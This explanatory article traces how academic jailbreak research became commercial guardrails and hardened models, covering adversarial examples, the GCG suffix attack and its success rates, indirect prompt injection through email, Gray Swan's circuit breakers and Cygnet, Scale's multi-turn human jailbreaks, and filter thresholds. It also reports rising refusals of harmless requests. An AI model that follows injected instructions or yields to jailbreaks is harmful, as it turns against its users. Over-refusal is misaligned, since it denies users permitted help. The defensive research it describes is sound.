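# Robustness startups: how academic jailbreak defenses became commercial products

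## What a jailbreak defense is, and which companies came out of the research

Robustness startups protect machine-learning systems against people who try to make them fail. The name comes from research, where a robust model is one that works as intended even on inputs designed to break it. Four such companies, Robust Intelligence, Lakera, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, came to work on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse, and a jailbreak defense is anything that makes jailbreaks harder to carry out or easier to catch. The research began with image recognition, about ten years before the products.

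### From altered pictures to jailbreaks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice could make an image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into categories) give a wrong answer. They found these changes by calculating which adjustments would most increase the network's error. The same changes could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

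Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a photograph x of a panda, which the network labels correctly, and a near-copy x̃, which it labels as something else. The distance between them, ‖x − x̃‖, is so small that the two look identical. Experimenters usually cap that distance, for instance by letting the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. An attack within the cap succeeds if it changes the label, and a defense is measured by how accurate the network remains under attack.

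The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented a fast way to generate these examples, and training on them lowered the network's error on a standard set of handwritten digits. But adversarial training makes a classifier sharply worse on other measures, according to *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021). The PixMix method, which mixes fractals and similar images into the training pictures, improved five safety measures at once but did little against a deliberate attacker. On one common benchmark, where the attacker could change each pixel by at most 2/255, it lowered the error rate from 91.3% to 82.1%.

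Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that the best defenses for image models are "almost never used in practice". They attributed this to the computation the defenses require, the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the fact that each defense usually covers only a narrow class of attack. Anyone who sells a defense for language models faces the same three problems.

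The same paper extended this research to chatbots. Users had already found wordings that got round a model's training, typically by setting up a misleading scenario, but this took ingenuity and manual effort. Zou and colleagues automated the process. Their program used the weights of small open models (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour) to search for a string of characters that, when added to the end of a request, makes a model more likely to comply. On Vicuna, an open model, the strings produced 99 of the 100 harmful behaviours tested. They also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. The attack success rate (the share of attacks that work) reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Such a rate means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker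 had. The models are now several generations old, but the result showed that the 2013 finding also applied to chatbots: an attack built on one network can work on another.

In other respects, text is harder to defend than pictures. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move to language models left the field with problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so it makes sense to limit the size of the change. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so an attacker may write anything, at any length. There is also no formal definition of "harmful", so researchers tend to have another language model judge the outputs, and that model makes mistakes. A defense that contains a similar filter can get a nearly perfect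 score and still miss the prompts that the judge misses.

Automated search for attacks also works poorly on text, and the strongest attacks often come from human experts. A static test of a defense runs a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows about the defense and adjusts to it. Image researchers could run strong adaptive tests by computer, but a good adaptive test for a language model may need skilled people, which makes it expensive.

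Prompt injection is a related attack in which the attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model acts for the attacker. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Unlike a jailbreak, which is usually the user's attempt to get round the developer's rules, an indirect injection targets the user, who may know nothing about it.

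Commercial usage blurs the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection. Goldman (2024), in *Lakera snags $20 million*, lists harmful content, data theft and unauthorized actions as effects of prompt injection, and describes Lakera's online game Gandalf as a "jailbreaking" game in which players practise prompt injection. A buyer comparing test results has to check which of the two attacks the tester used.

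### What a company can sell, and to whom

A hardened model is one that has been trained further so that the model itself resists attack. A guardrail is a separate filter that leaves the model unchanged but inspects its inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags some of them. Companies also sell attack testing, or red teaming, in which they attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures. The customer gets a list of weaknesses but still has to fix them.

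Most published defenses fit this scheme. Rando and colleagues list training on known attacks, training against simulated disturbances inside the model, external classifiers, and random changes to the input before the model reads it. Both kinds of training produce a hardened model, and an external classifier is a guardrail. In their view, none of these methods produces a system whose security can be formally analysed or quantified. For image models, researchers had at least developed some "certified" defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee for changes below a stated size.

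Evaluating a guardrail requires both its detection rate, the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Either rate is easy to perfect by making the other worse. For example, a filter that blocks everything catches every attack but also flags every harmless request.

A company may offer more than one form of defense. Lakera Red tests a system before launch, and Lakera Guard filters its traffic afterwards, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera*. Dina (2026) reported in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that Haize Labs sold red teaming, guardrails, and tools for evaluation and monitoring.

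The defenses a customer can use depend on who holds the model's weights. Most potential customers are deployers, organisations that build a product or an internal tool on a model, usually one they did not train. David Haber, Lakera's chief executive, told Goldman that large businesses typically take an off-the-shelf model, like the one behind ChatGPT, and connect it to their own data in an application such as a customer-service chatbot. Deployers generally rent the model through an API, which lets their software send text to the provider's computers and get text back, while the weights stay with the provider.

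A deployer in that position cannot use a defense that needs those weights. It cannot run its own training method on the model, read the internal representations the model forms while composing an answer, or interrupt the answer based on them. Such defenses are available to the frontier labs, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. Everyone else can put a guardrail around the model, pay for attack testing, or switch to a model that a vendor has already hardened. Switching may mean giving up the model the deployer chose for its abilities.

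The restriction limits defenders more than attackers. Zou and colleagues developed their attack on open models and then used it against closed ones, but a defender who retrains an open model protects only that model.

Testers face the same limit, since prompts can reveal failures but no finite number of them can show that none remain. Haize Labs promised in a recruiting notice, *Research Intern, Fundamental Safety Tooling for LLMs*, to discover "all the ways" in which customers' models can fail. Yet in October 2024, when it announced work with the interpretability company Goodfire, Haize Labs wrote on its blog that red teaming had traditionally meant working through prompts alone. Providers also update their models silently, as Rando and colleagues point out, so a test report may describe a version that customers no longer use.

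### Four companies and their academic roots

| Company | Founders | Founded | Academic work behind it | First product | Owner in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Yaron Singer, Kojin Oshiba | 2019 | Singer's research at Harvard on algorithms, optimization and machine learning | "AI firewall" for predictive models | Cisco |
| Lakera | David Haber, Matthias Kraft, Mateo Rojas-Carulla | 2021 | A founder's doctorate on transfer learning and causality; no clear root in attack research | Testing of machine-vision systems | Check Point |
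| Haize Labs | Leonard Tang, Richard Liu, Steve Li | 2023 or 2024 | Tang's research at Harvard, partly on adversarial robustness | Safety-testing tools for language models | Beacon Software |
| Gray Swan | Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter | 2023 or later | Carnegie Mellon research on robust image models and on jailbreaks | Cygnet, a hardened model, among its earliest | Independent |

Lakera is the least academic of the four. Some accounts trace its founders to ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, and others to Google and Meta. Lakera describes itself as "co-founded by ex-Google and Meta ML engineers", and Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* repeats this description.

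The founders' biographies support that description only for Rojas-Carulla, who worked at Google, Facebook and the bank Credit Suisse, according to Citi's *Investing in Lakera to help protect GenAI apps from malicious prompts*. Haber and Kraft came from Daedalean, a company developing autonomous flight. Haber studied computer science at Imperial College London, according to The Org's *David Haber*, and Kraft earned a doctorate in theoretical physics there, according to Inovia's *Matthias Kraft biography*. Rojas-Carulla did his doctorate in a joint programme of Cambridge and Tübingen. None of these biographies mentions ETH, and the association with it may come partly from Lakera's headquarters being in Zurich.

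The closest thing Lakera has to an academic origin is Rojas-Carulla's doctoral work. His student profile at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Mateo Rojas-Carulla*, describes research on transfer learning and on causality as a language for "distribution shift", in which a model receives data unlike its training data. This is related to adversarial robustness but involves no adversary. Lakera later hired academics, including Niklas Pfister, formerly an associate professor of statistics in Copenhagen.

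Lakera also started outside language. Zonebourse's *Mateo Rojas-Carulla*, an entry in a financial database, describes it as a machine-vision company whose products check that image-recognition systems perform safely and as customers expect. By October 2023, the company was announcing protection for language models and citing its founders' decade in aerospace and healthcare as its qualification (Lakera, 2023).

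Robust Intelligence came out of a university, though less directly than its name suggests. Singer was a Harvard professor, and Oshiba was an undergraduate who took his graduate seminar and then wrote papers with him. On its site, in *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, the company credits Singer with results in machine learning, algorithms and optimization. Sequoia Capital, the venture firm that first invested in the company, traces the idea to Singer's earlier advertising startup, where he saw that algorithms go wrong when they treat a model's uncertain predictions as facts. This concern applies to ordinary errors as much as to attacks.

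The first customer, the travel company Expedia, also wanted the "AI firewall" more for quality control than for security. It agreed to buy the product in September 2020, when it was still a mock-up made in design software. Sequoia and Global Venturing both date the company to 2019; CTech's *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer’s Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security* gives 2021, which is later than the Expedia deal and so can't be right. The company switched to language models in 2023, after a large prospective client asked whether the firewall was still relevant. Singer gave two engineers under Oshiba six weeks to build a prototype. These details come from Sequoia, which has an interest in a good story, but they are easier to believe because they hardly flatter the company.

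Students started Haize Labs. In eMerge Americas' speaker biography, *Leonard Tang*, Tang lists adversarial robustness, mathematical reasoning, computational neuroscience, interpretability and language models as research subjects at Harvard, and mentions leaving a Stanford doctorate before it began. *PixMix*, the 2021 paper on image classifiers, confirms the robustness research, as Tang co-wrote it with Andy Zou and others. Zou later led the 2023 jailbreak paper. AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang* gives 2023 as the year Haize Labs was founded, while Dina gives 2024.

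Gray Swan is the clearest case of research turning into a company. Its *Research-First AI Security* names Fredrikson and Kolter as co-founders. Both co-wrote the 2023 jailbreak paper, which lists them at Carnegie Mellon and doesn't mention Gray Swan, so the company probably came later. Both had worked on image models before that paper. Kolter co-wrote papers on provable defenses in 2018 and 2019, and Fredrikson co-wrote one on "globally-robust" networks in 2021.

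Gray Swan's bibliography, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, includes papers that neither founder co-wrote, such as *AugMix*, a 2020 method for training image classifiers. The company also calls the 2023 attack the first fully automated method for jailbreaking language models, but the original paper presented it as an improvement on earlier automatic methods. In the paper's tests, one of those methods, AutoPrompt, had a 25% success rate, compared with 88% for the new attack on the same task.

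Even so, it takes few steps to get from the research to a product. In June 2024 Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and others published circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. They presented it as a defense against the jailbreaks that had followed their own July 2023 attack.

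## Retraining the model: circuit breakers and Gray Swan's Cygnet

Circuit breakers were as much a company project as an academic one. Zou, Phan and colleagues presented the method in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, and nine of the ten authors listed Gray Swan as an affiliation. Their main results table included Cygnet, a language model that Gray Swan began selling the following month. They publicly released the method's code and a retrained open model, but disclosed only that Cygnet combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling a model's representations.

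### How the method works

Developers usually make a chatbot safe through refusal training, in which they show it harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests. The model can still write the harmful answer, and a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Adversarial training on known jailbreaks often leaves the model open to new ones.

Circuit breakers act on the model's internal states instead. Each layer of a language model turns each piece of text it reads or writes into a long list of numbers, which researchers call a representation. An attacker can word a request for a bomb recipe in many ways, but Zou and colleagues argued that the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on which attack produced it. A defender who trains the model to disrupt that representation therefore doesn't need to know the attack.

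The method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains text that should trigger the disruption. To make it, the researchers had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They then removed examples whose wording was too close to HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests they planned to test on. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before: ordinary instructional conversations and a collection of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusal. For Llama-3, an open model from Meta, they added examples of refusals so that retraining wouldn't weaken the model's existing ones.

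Llama-3's refusals also complicated training, because a model that refuses well seldom reaches the harmful state that circuit breakers are meant to disrupt. The researchers worked around this by removing the harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and keeping the answers, so the model processed the harmful text as if its refusal had already failed.

Training uses two copies of the model. The original, M, stays frozen, while the copy M_cb gets small trainable add-ons called adapters. Both copies read the same text, and the program compares their representations using these formulas:

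```
Rerouting loss:  L_s = ReLU( cosine_sim( rep_M(x_s), rep_Mcb(x_s) ) )
Retain loss:     L_r = ‖ rep_M(x_r) − rep_Mcb(x_r) ‖₂
Total loss:      L   = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r
Weights:         c_s = α(1 − t/2T),   c_r = α · t/2T
```

Here x_s is a text from the circuit breaker set, x_r is a text from the retain set, and rep is a copy's representation of the text. The current training step is t, the total number of steps is T, and α is a constant. Training adjusts the adapters to reduce L.

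The rerouting loss measures how closely the directions in which the original model and the retrained copy represent a harmful text match. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the original model represents a harmful text as (1, 0). If the retrained copy represents it as (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, the similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and so is the loss. If the copy's vector turns to (0, 1), the loss falls to 0. Turning further, to (−0.6, 0.8), leaves the loss at 0 because the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers chose a right angle to the original as their target because they wanted a representation that was as little use as possible for writing the harmful answer.

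The retain loss is the distance between the two copies' vectors for a harmless text. If the text's vector moved from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the distance would be √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89, and training would tend to move the vector back toward (1, 0).

For Llama-3, the researchers set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps. On the schedule above, the weight on the rerouting loss (c_s) starts at almost 10 and the weight on the retain loss (c_r) at almost 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5.

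In the two-dimensional example, suppose one copy of the model turns every vector, harmful or harmless, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and another copy changes nothing. Halfway through training, the first copy has a total loss of 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5, while the unchanged copy has a loss of 7.5. At the end, the first copy's loss is about 7.1 and the unchanged copy's is 5. Early training therefore favours disruption even if it damages the vectors for harmless text, and later training gives more weight to repairing that damage.

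The procedure took 20 minutes on a single data-centre graphics chip, and the rerouting loss applied to only two of the model's layers, 10 and 20. To check that it worked, the researchers gave the retrained Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, its representations diverged sharply from the original model's before it generated any text. A model in this state tends to produce incoherent text or a refusal.

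### What the 2024 tests found

Zou and colleagues retrained two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them against nine kinds of attack. They used a classifier to evaluate the answers and checked its results by hand. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded under some of these attacks, followed by two measures of the models' ordinary ability.

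| | Mistral, original | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GCG (automated search for a suffix) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling (the attacker starts the answer) | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
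| Input embedding (numbers in place of words) | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Average, all nine attacks and no attack | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench, conversation (higher is better) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
| Open LLM, knowledge and reasoning (higher is better) | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

The comparison with adversarial training is the best evidence for the central idea. The adversarially trained Mistral had been trained against GCG, the automated attack from the 2023 jailbreak paper, and resisted it better than the circuit-breaker version did. But it failed more than twice as often as the circuit-breaker version against PAIR, which was not part of its training. The circuit-breaker models had not been trained on any of these attacks.

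Several of the attacks searched for weaknesses in the retrained models directly, some with full access to the weights, which made the test harder than replaying old prompts. But Zou and colleagues don't describe building any attack specifically to get around circuit breakers.

Scores on both benchmarks of ordinary ability fell by less than 1%. Refusals of harmless requests rose more noticeably. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. The researchers pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests, but a deployer already running Llama-3 would care more that its model's refusal rate nearly tripled.

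A later replication found a somewhat larger loss of ability. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, reports that the released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, well above the original model's 6.44, even though safety training usually lowers the score. When the researchers retrained Llama-3 from the published recipe, it scored 0.18 below the original. They didn't investigate the discrepancy, and they used a different judge from the 2024 paper, so the absolute scores aren't comparable. A loss of 0.18 on a ten-point scale is modest, but it suggests that tests of the released model alone would understate how much the method reduces ability.

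The method also worked on a model that accepts images. Zou and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the 8/255 common in research on image classifiers. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 91.0% to 14.3%, while a written instruction to avoid harmful answers didn't help (96.2%). The researchers acknowledged that circuit breakers can't solve the older problem of adversarial examples, in which an attacker makes a classifier mislabel an image, because no label is harmful in itself.

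The researchers tested the retraining on AI agents, which act through software tools, by writing 100 harmful requests, such as sending a fraudulent email. When they forced the model to begin its response with a tool call, it complied with 82% of the requests before retraining and 14% afterwards.

In another experiment, the researchers divided their harmful training text into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted best in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. A company that uses circuit breakers therefore still needs a good list of the harms it wants to prevent, even though it doesn't need a list of attacks.

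### Cygnet as a product

Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024 with an automated testing tool called Shade and a language model called Cygnet. In its launch statement, Gray Swan (2024) called Cygnet an "illustration" of a model tuned for maximal safety. The company built Cygnet on Llama-3 and said it was "significantly more resilient" to powerful attacks than the best existing models and kept Llama-3's key capabilities.

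Eight of the nine attacks in the June paper never succeeded against Cygnet, and the exception, input embedding, requires access that an ordinary user of a hosted model doesn't have. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama-3 on both ability measures. Zou and colleagues described the fall in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but their averages fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48.

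Outsiders couldn't reproduce these results because the other techniques in Cygnet were secret. The paper's table of refused harmless requests also omits Cygnet, so a customer couldn't tell how much of Cygnet's resistance came from refusing more requests.

On its product page, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, Gray Swan offered a free chat window, where it invited everyone to "stress-test its safeguards", and a paid API in the same format as OpenAI's, so that customers could switch with little reprogramming. Organisations that wanted to keep their data in-house could run Cygnet on their own machines. Alongside this hardened model, Gray Swan was already selling a kind of filter, a moderation service that judged whether a text was harmful. The company promised "unparalleled safety and security" but admitted that no existing model could guarantee absolute safety.

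Gray Swan presented Cygnet partly as an advertisement for a service that would protect other companies' models. It addressed companies with their own models in both the launch statement and the product page. In the launch statement, it invited them to get in touch about making those models as resilient as Cygnet, and on the product page it announced plans to extend the approach to models "large and small". The service mattered commercially because Cygnet had only eight billion weights, and a customer that needed the abilities of a much larger model would have wanted that model protected instead.

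The first serious outside test came within two weeks of the launch. Scale AI, which itself sells red teaming, had experienced testers attack four defenses in conversations of any length. Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that, on both the open circuit-breaker model and Cygnet, the testers obtained harmful answers to more than half of the test requests. The researchers warned against comparing Cygnet's result directly with its earlier scores of zero, because they had copied the automated results from the June paper instead of repeating those attacks, and their instructions to the model may have differed from that paper's.

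Li and colleagues sent their results to the developers of all the defenses before publication. They thanked Zou, Phan and Hendrycks for feedback, and Gray Swan for permission to attack Cygnet. None of the circuit-breaker researchers appears to have published a reply, though the conclusion of their own paper limits its claim of dramatic improvement to "single-turn conversations", where the attacker sends one message and gets one answer.

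On that narrow reading, Scale's result doesn't contradict the paper's claim, but it does contradict broader language elsewhere in the paper. The researchers had written of leaving the "cat-and-mouse paradigm" behind and resisting unforeseen attacks, and they hadn't foreseen an attack through conversation with a patient human. The result is also evidence against the idea that the harmful representation is the same whichever attack produces it, at least in the form that 20 minutes of training can exploit.

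### Who adopted circuit breakers

On *Cygnet v1.0.0*, the page for the chat window, Gray Swan told users to "stay tuned" for new applications and models, but the company seems never to have released a later or larger Cygnet. Gray Swan announced a $40 million investment in May 2026. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) described a platform with three parts: Cygnal, a guardrail; Shade, a testing tool; and Arena, a public red-teaming competition. The announcement didn't mention Cygnet, and the company seems to have let the product lapse without saying so.

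No frontier lab or deployer appears to have said publicly that it runs circuit breakers. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came closest. In a draft risk framework dated February 2025, xAI (2025) cited the circuit breakers paper and named the method as one of three safeguards it "may potentially utilize" in future models, along with refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. The draft listed only possible safeguards, so it isn't evidence that xAI ever used the method. In a revised framework that August, xAI (2025) dropped circuit breakers from the list and added system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It gave no reason for the change, and xAI (2026) kept the August list in its framework of June 2026.

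Labs could also use circuit breakers without announcing it, since they publish little about how they train their models and the method is free for anyone to copy. In February 2025, an interviewer asked Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder who also sits on OpenAI's board, whether AI companies would want to do this work themselves. Kolter (2025), in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, replied that the labs "are not the market for our adversarial robustness product". He said they bought Gray Swan's testing but regarded model safety as a core technology and would want to build it in-house. He expected to sell robustness to other businesses.

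Researchers did take up the method. Zou and colleagues published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024, and researchers still test new defenses against circuit breakers. *TraceRouter++* (November 2026) makes this comparison on small Llama-3 and Mistral models, much as the original paper did. Gray Swan's free circuit-breaker model, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*, had 4,482 downloads in one month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some of those downloads could have come from deployers, but the count can't show that, and the papers suggest that many came from researchers looking for a baseline.

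### Why sell a filter instead?

In 2024 Zou and colleagues dismissed filters on inputs and outputs as "cumbersome, resource-intensive" and often vulnerable to attack. Two years later, a filter was Gray Swan's main protective product. The company doesn't appear to have explained the change publicly, but the obstacles to selling a retrained model are fairly easy to see.

The most obvious explanation is access to weights. Most deployers can't retrain the models they rent, and the frontier labs, according to Kolter, prefer to do the hardening themselves. The potential market for a filter is much larger. Computing time is an unlikely explanation, because the published procedure took 20 minutes, although a much larger model would need more.

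Customers also disagree about what a model should refuse. Kolter gave the example of a customer-service company that doesn't want its chatbot to write code. Writing code isn't harmful, and the published circuit breakers target content that a model should never produce for anyone. The method could in principle cover other content, since the training set determines what it disrupts. But each customer would then need its own training set and retrained model, and would need both again whenever it moved to a newer model. According to Link, Cygnal enforces policies that each business defines for itself. In early 2025, Kolter still listed adversarial training alongside filters as something to sell to businesses, so the company probably narrowed its offer later.

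The threat that worried buyers was also changing. In the same conversation, Kolter called prompt injection "the single blocker" to widespread use of agents. An injected instruction may request an ordinary action, such as forwarding a document, which need not resemble the harmful texts in the circuit breaker set. The 2024 agent tests used openly harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about this case.

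Early evidence also suggested that monitoring a model could provide much of the protection that retraining did. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect harm in a model's representations and stop the answer, without changing the model. On Llama-3, across four attacks and a test with no attack, the better probe allowed 6.8% of harmful requests through, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers and 32.6% for the original model. Both defenses refused 6.2% of harmless requests. The test was easier for the probes because the attacker didn't know about them. Like circuit breakers, probes need access to the model's internals.

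On its research page, Gray Swan still calls circuit breakers the "first adversarially robust alignment technique", without mentioning that the paper's conclusion describes the method as limited to single-turn conversations.

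## Filtering prompts and outputs: how Lakera Guard, Cygnal and AI Firewall work

Lakera, Gray Swan and Robust Intelligence each sold a guardrail, or filter, for other companies' AI applications. Check Point now sells Lakera Guard under the name AI Guardrails, Gray Swan still sells Cygnal, and Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall appears to have become part of Cisco AI Defense.

### One request, from question to answer

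Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads employees' email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward a contract to a stranger. The company has set up Cygnal to guard the assistant, following the steps in Gray Swan's *How Cygnal Works*.

An employee asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's email. Before the request goes to the model, the assistant's code sends the conversation to Cygnal, which returns a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means the text is more likely to break the company's rules. If the request scores 0.03, the code lets it through because the score is below the threshold, which is 0.5 in Gray Swan's sample program. The model then responds with a tool call to open the inbox, and the code can have Cygnal check that call before running it.

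The emails then come back as a tool result. This is the first point where a filter could find the attack, since the employee's request was harmless. For tool results, Cygnal also gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text contains an indirect prompt injection. If the planted instruction scores 0.92, the code can stop before the model reads it. If Cygnal misses the instruction and the model follows it, Cygnal can still catch the attack when the model calls the tool to forward the contract. Finally, the code can have Cygnal check the summary before the employee sees it.

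All of these checks are optional. Each one adds a delay, but Cygnal can only flag an injection in text that the deployer sends it. For chatbots, Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends checking the question and answer together after the model has finished writing. This gives the filter more context, and the deployer pays for one check instead of two. Checking the question before the model runs saves the cost of running the model on an attack and can keep sensitive data from reaching an outside provider. An agent may act before it gives its final answer, so Check Point recommends checking each step of its work, including the descriptions of its tools, which can also contain planted instructions.

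The filter returns its findings to the deployer's code, which can block the message, ask the user to confirm, or only make a note for the security team. Gray Swan lets customers set individual rules to "Observe", which logs violations without raising the score. Check Point offers a similar setting for a whole project.

A deployer must also decide what happens when the filter fails. Gray Swan's sample program "fails closed", blocking any request that Cygnal couldn't check. But LiteLLM's software for routing requests to models, by default, lets a request through unchecked if Cygnal returns an error or doesn't answer within 30 seconds, according to LiteLLM's guide *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*.

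### Where the filter sits

In the email example, the assistant's own code calls the filter, so the developer controls what the filter sees, but someone has to add the calls to every application. Cisco concedes that doing this across a real system of agents "means touching a lot of code".

A company can instead route all its AI traffic through a gateway, a server between its applications and the models they use, and run the filter there. Security staff can then apply rules to many applications without asking each development team to change its program. Cisco sells AI Defense in both forms, according to its *AI Defense Inspection API*. AI Defense can also connect to a model provider's own service. For business customers of Anthropic's Claude, it checks each prompt, along with earlier tool calls and their results, before the model runs.

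Where the filter runs also determines who receives the traffic. A hosted filter may send its vendor more than the deployer expects. LiteLLM warns that a customer who uses Cygnal to check only the model's answers still sends Gray Swan the user's prompts and the tool results, because Cygnal judges each answer in context. Check Point and Gray Swan also offer versions that customers can run on their own machines.

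### What a threshold trades away

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Check Point offers four settings instead of a numeric threshold. Its *Policies* page describes L1 as "Lenient", with very few false positives if any, and L4 as "Paranoid", with very few missed attacks but more false positives. L4 is the default, and Check Point warns customers to configure the product to avoid a high false-positive rate. A tester who keeps the default will therefore measure the filter at its strictest setting, which may not be the one customers use.

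Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so most of a filter's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low. The table uses invented rates to show this effect on 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Attacks caught | 70 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 100 | 1,998 |
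| Share of flags that are real attacks | 41% | 5% |
| Harmless agent tasks interrupted, at 20 checks per task | 2% | 33% |

The strict threshold catches 25 more attacks but also raises about 1,900 more false alarms. The last row assumes that errors at each check are independent. They probably aren't, but the calculation shows why a false-alarm rate that a chatbot's users would tolerate can make an agent unusable.

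Lakera's researchers put this choice into a formula. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, define the value of a defense to a developer as

```
V = (1 − λ) · Q + λ · R
```

where Q measures security, R measures usefulness, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. They suggest using the share of attackers who never succeed for Q, and the share of legitimate users who are never blocked for R. If everyone sends a single message and every attack that gets past the filter works, the lenient filter in the table has Q = 0.70 and R = 0.999, and the strict one has Q = 0.95 and R = 0.98. The lenient filter is the better choice only if λ is above about 0.93. A developer who cares that much about usability isn't necessarily careless, since a shop's chatbot may have nothing worth stealing.

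Real attackers try more than once. If the strict filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Pfister and colleagues therefore recommend ending a session after a set number of flags. With a limit of three, the same attacker's chance falls to 14%. In their experiment, a limit of three stopped 75% of the attacks that none of their individual defenses had caught, but it also locked out some legitimate users.

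False-positive rates depend heavily on whose requests the filter screens. Pfister and colleagues tested defenses on 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and on 60 harmless prompts that they had written to look suspicious, and most of the defenses did much worse on the suspicious-looking ones. A vendor's average rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate at, for instance, an IT help desk, where people have honest reasons to write about passwords. Check Point advises customers to run the filter without blocking at first, and considers about 6,000 representative data points enough to calibrate it. It also provides a simulator that shows how each setting would have treated a customer's past traffic, though the simulator can't identify attacks that every setting missed.

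### How the three products differ

| | Lakera Guard, now Check Point AI Guardrails | Cygnal | AI Firewall | Cisco AI Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Prompts, documents, answers, tool calls, tool results, tool descriptions | Prompts, answers, tool calls, tool results | Prompts and answers | Prompts, answers, tool calls, tool results |
| How the customer sets policy | Picks detectors and a sensitivity level; can add rules in plain language | Writes rules in plain language | Uses standard rules, plus others generated from tests of its model | Picks rules from a list |
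| What it returns | Flagged or not, with optional confidence levels | A score from 0 to 1 and the rules broken | Blocked or allowed | A verdict such as allow or block |
| What the maker discloses about the models inside | How often they change, but not what they are | An optional reasoning step, but no model name | Only that it uses "AI threat classification models" | Text-pattern rules combined with machine-learning models, but no model names |

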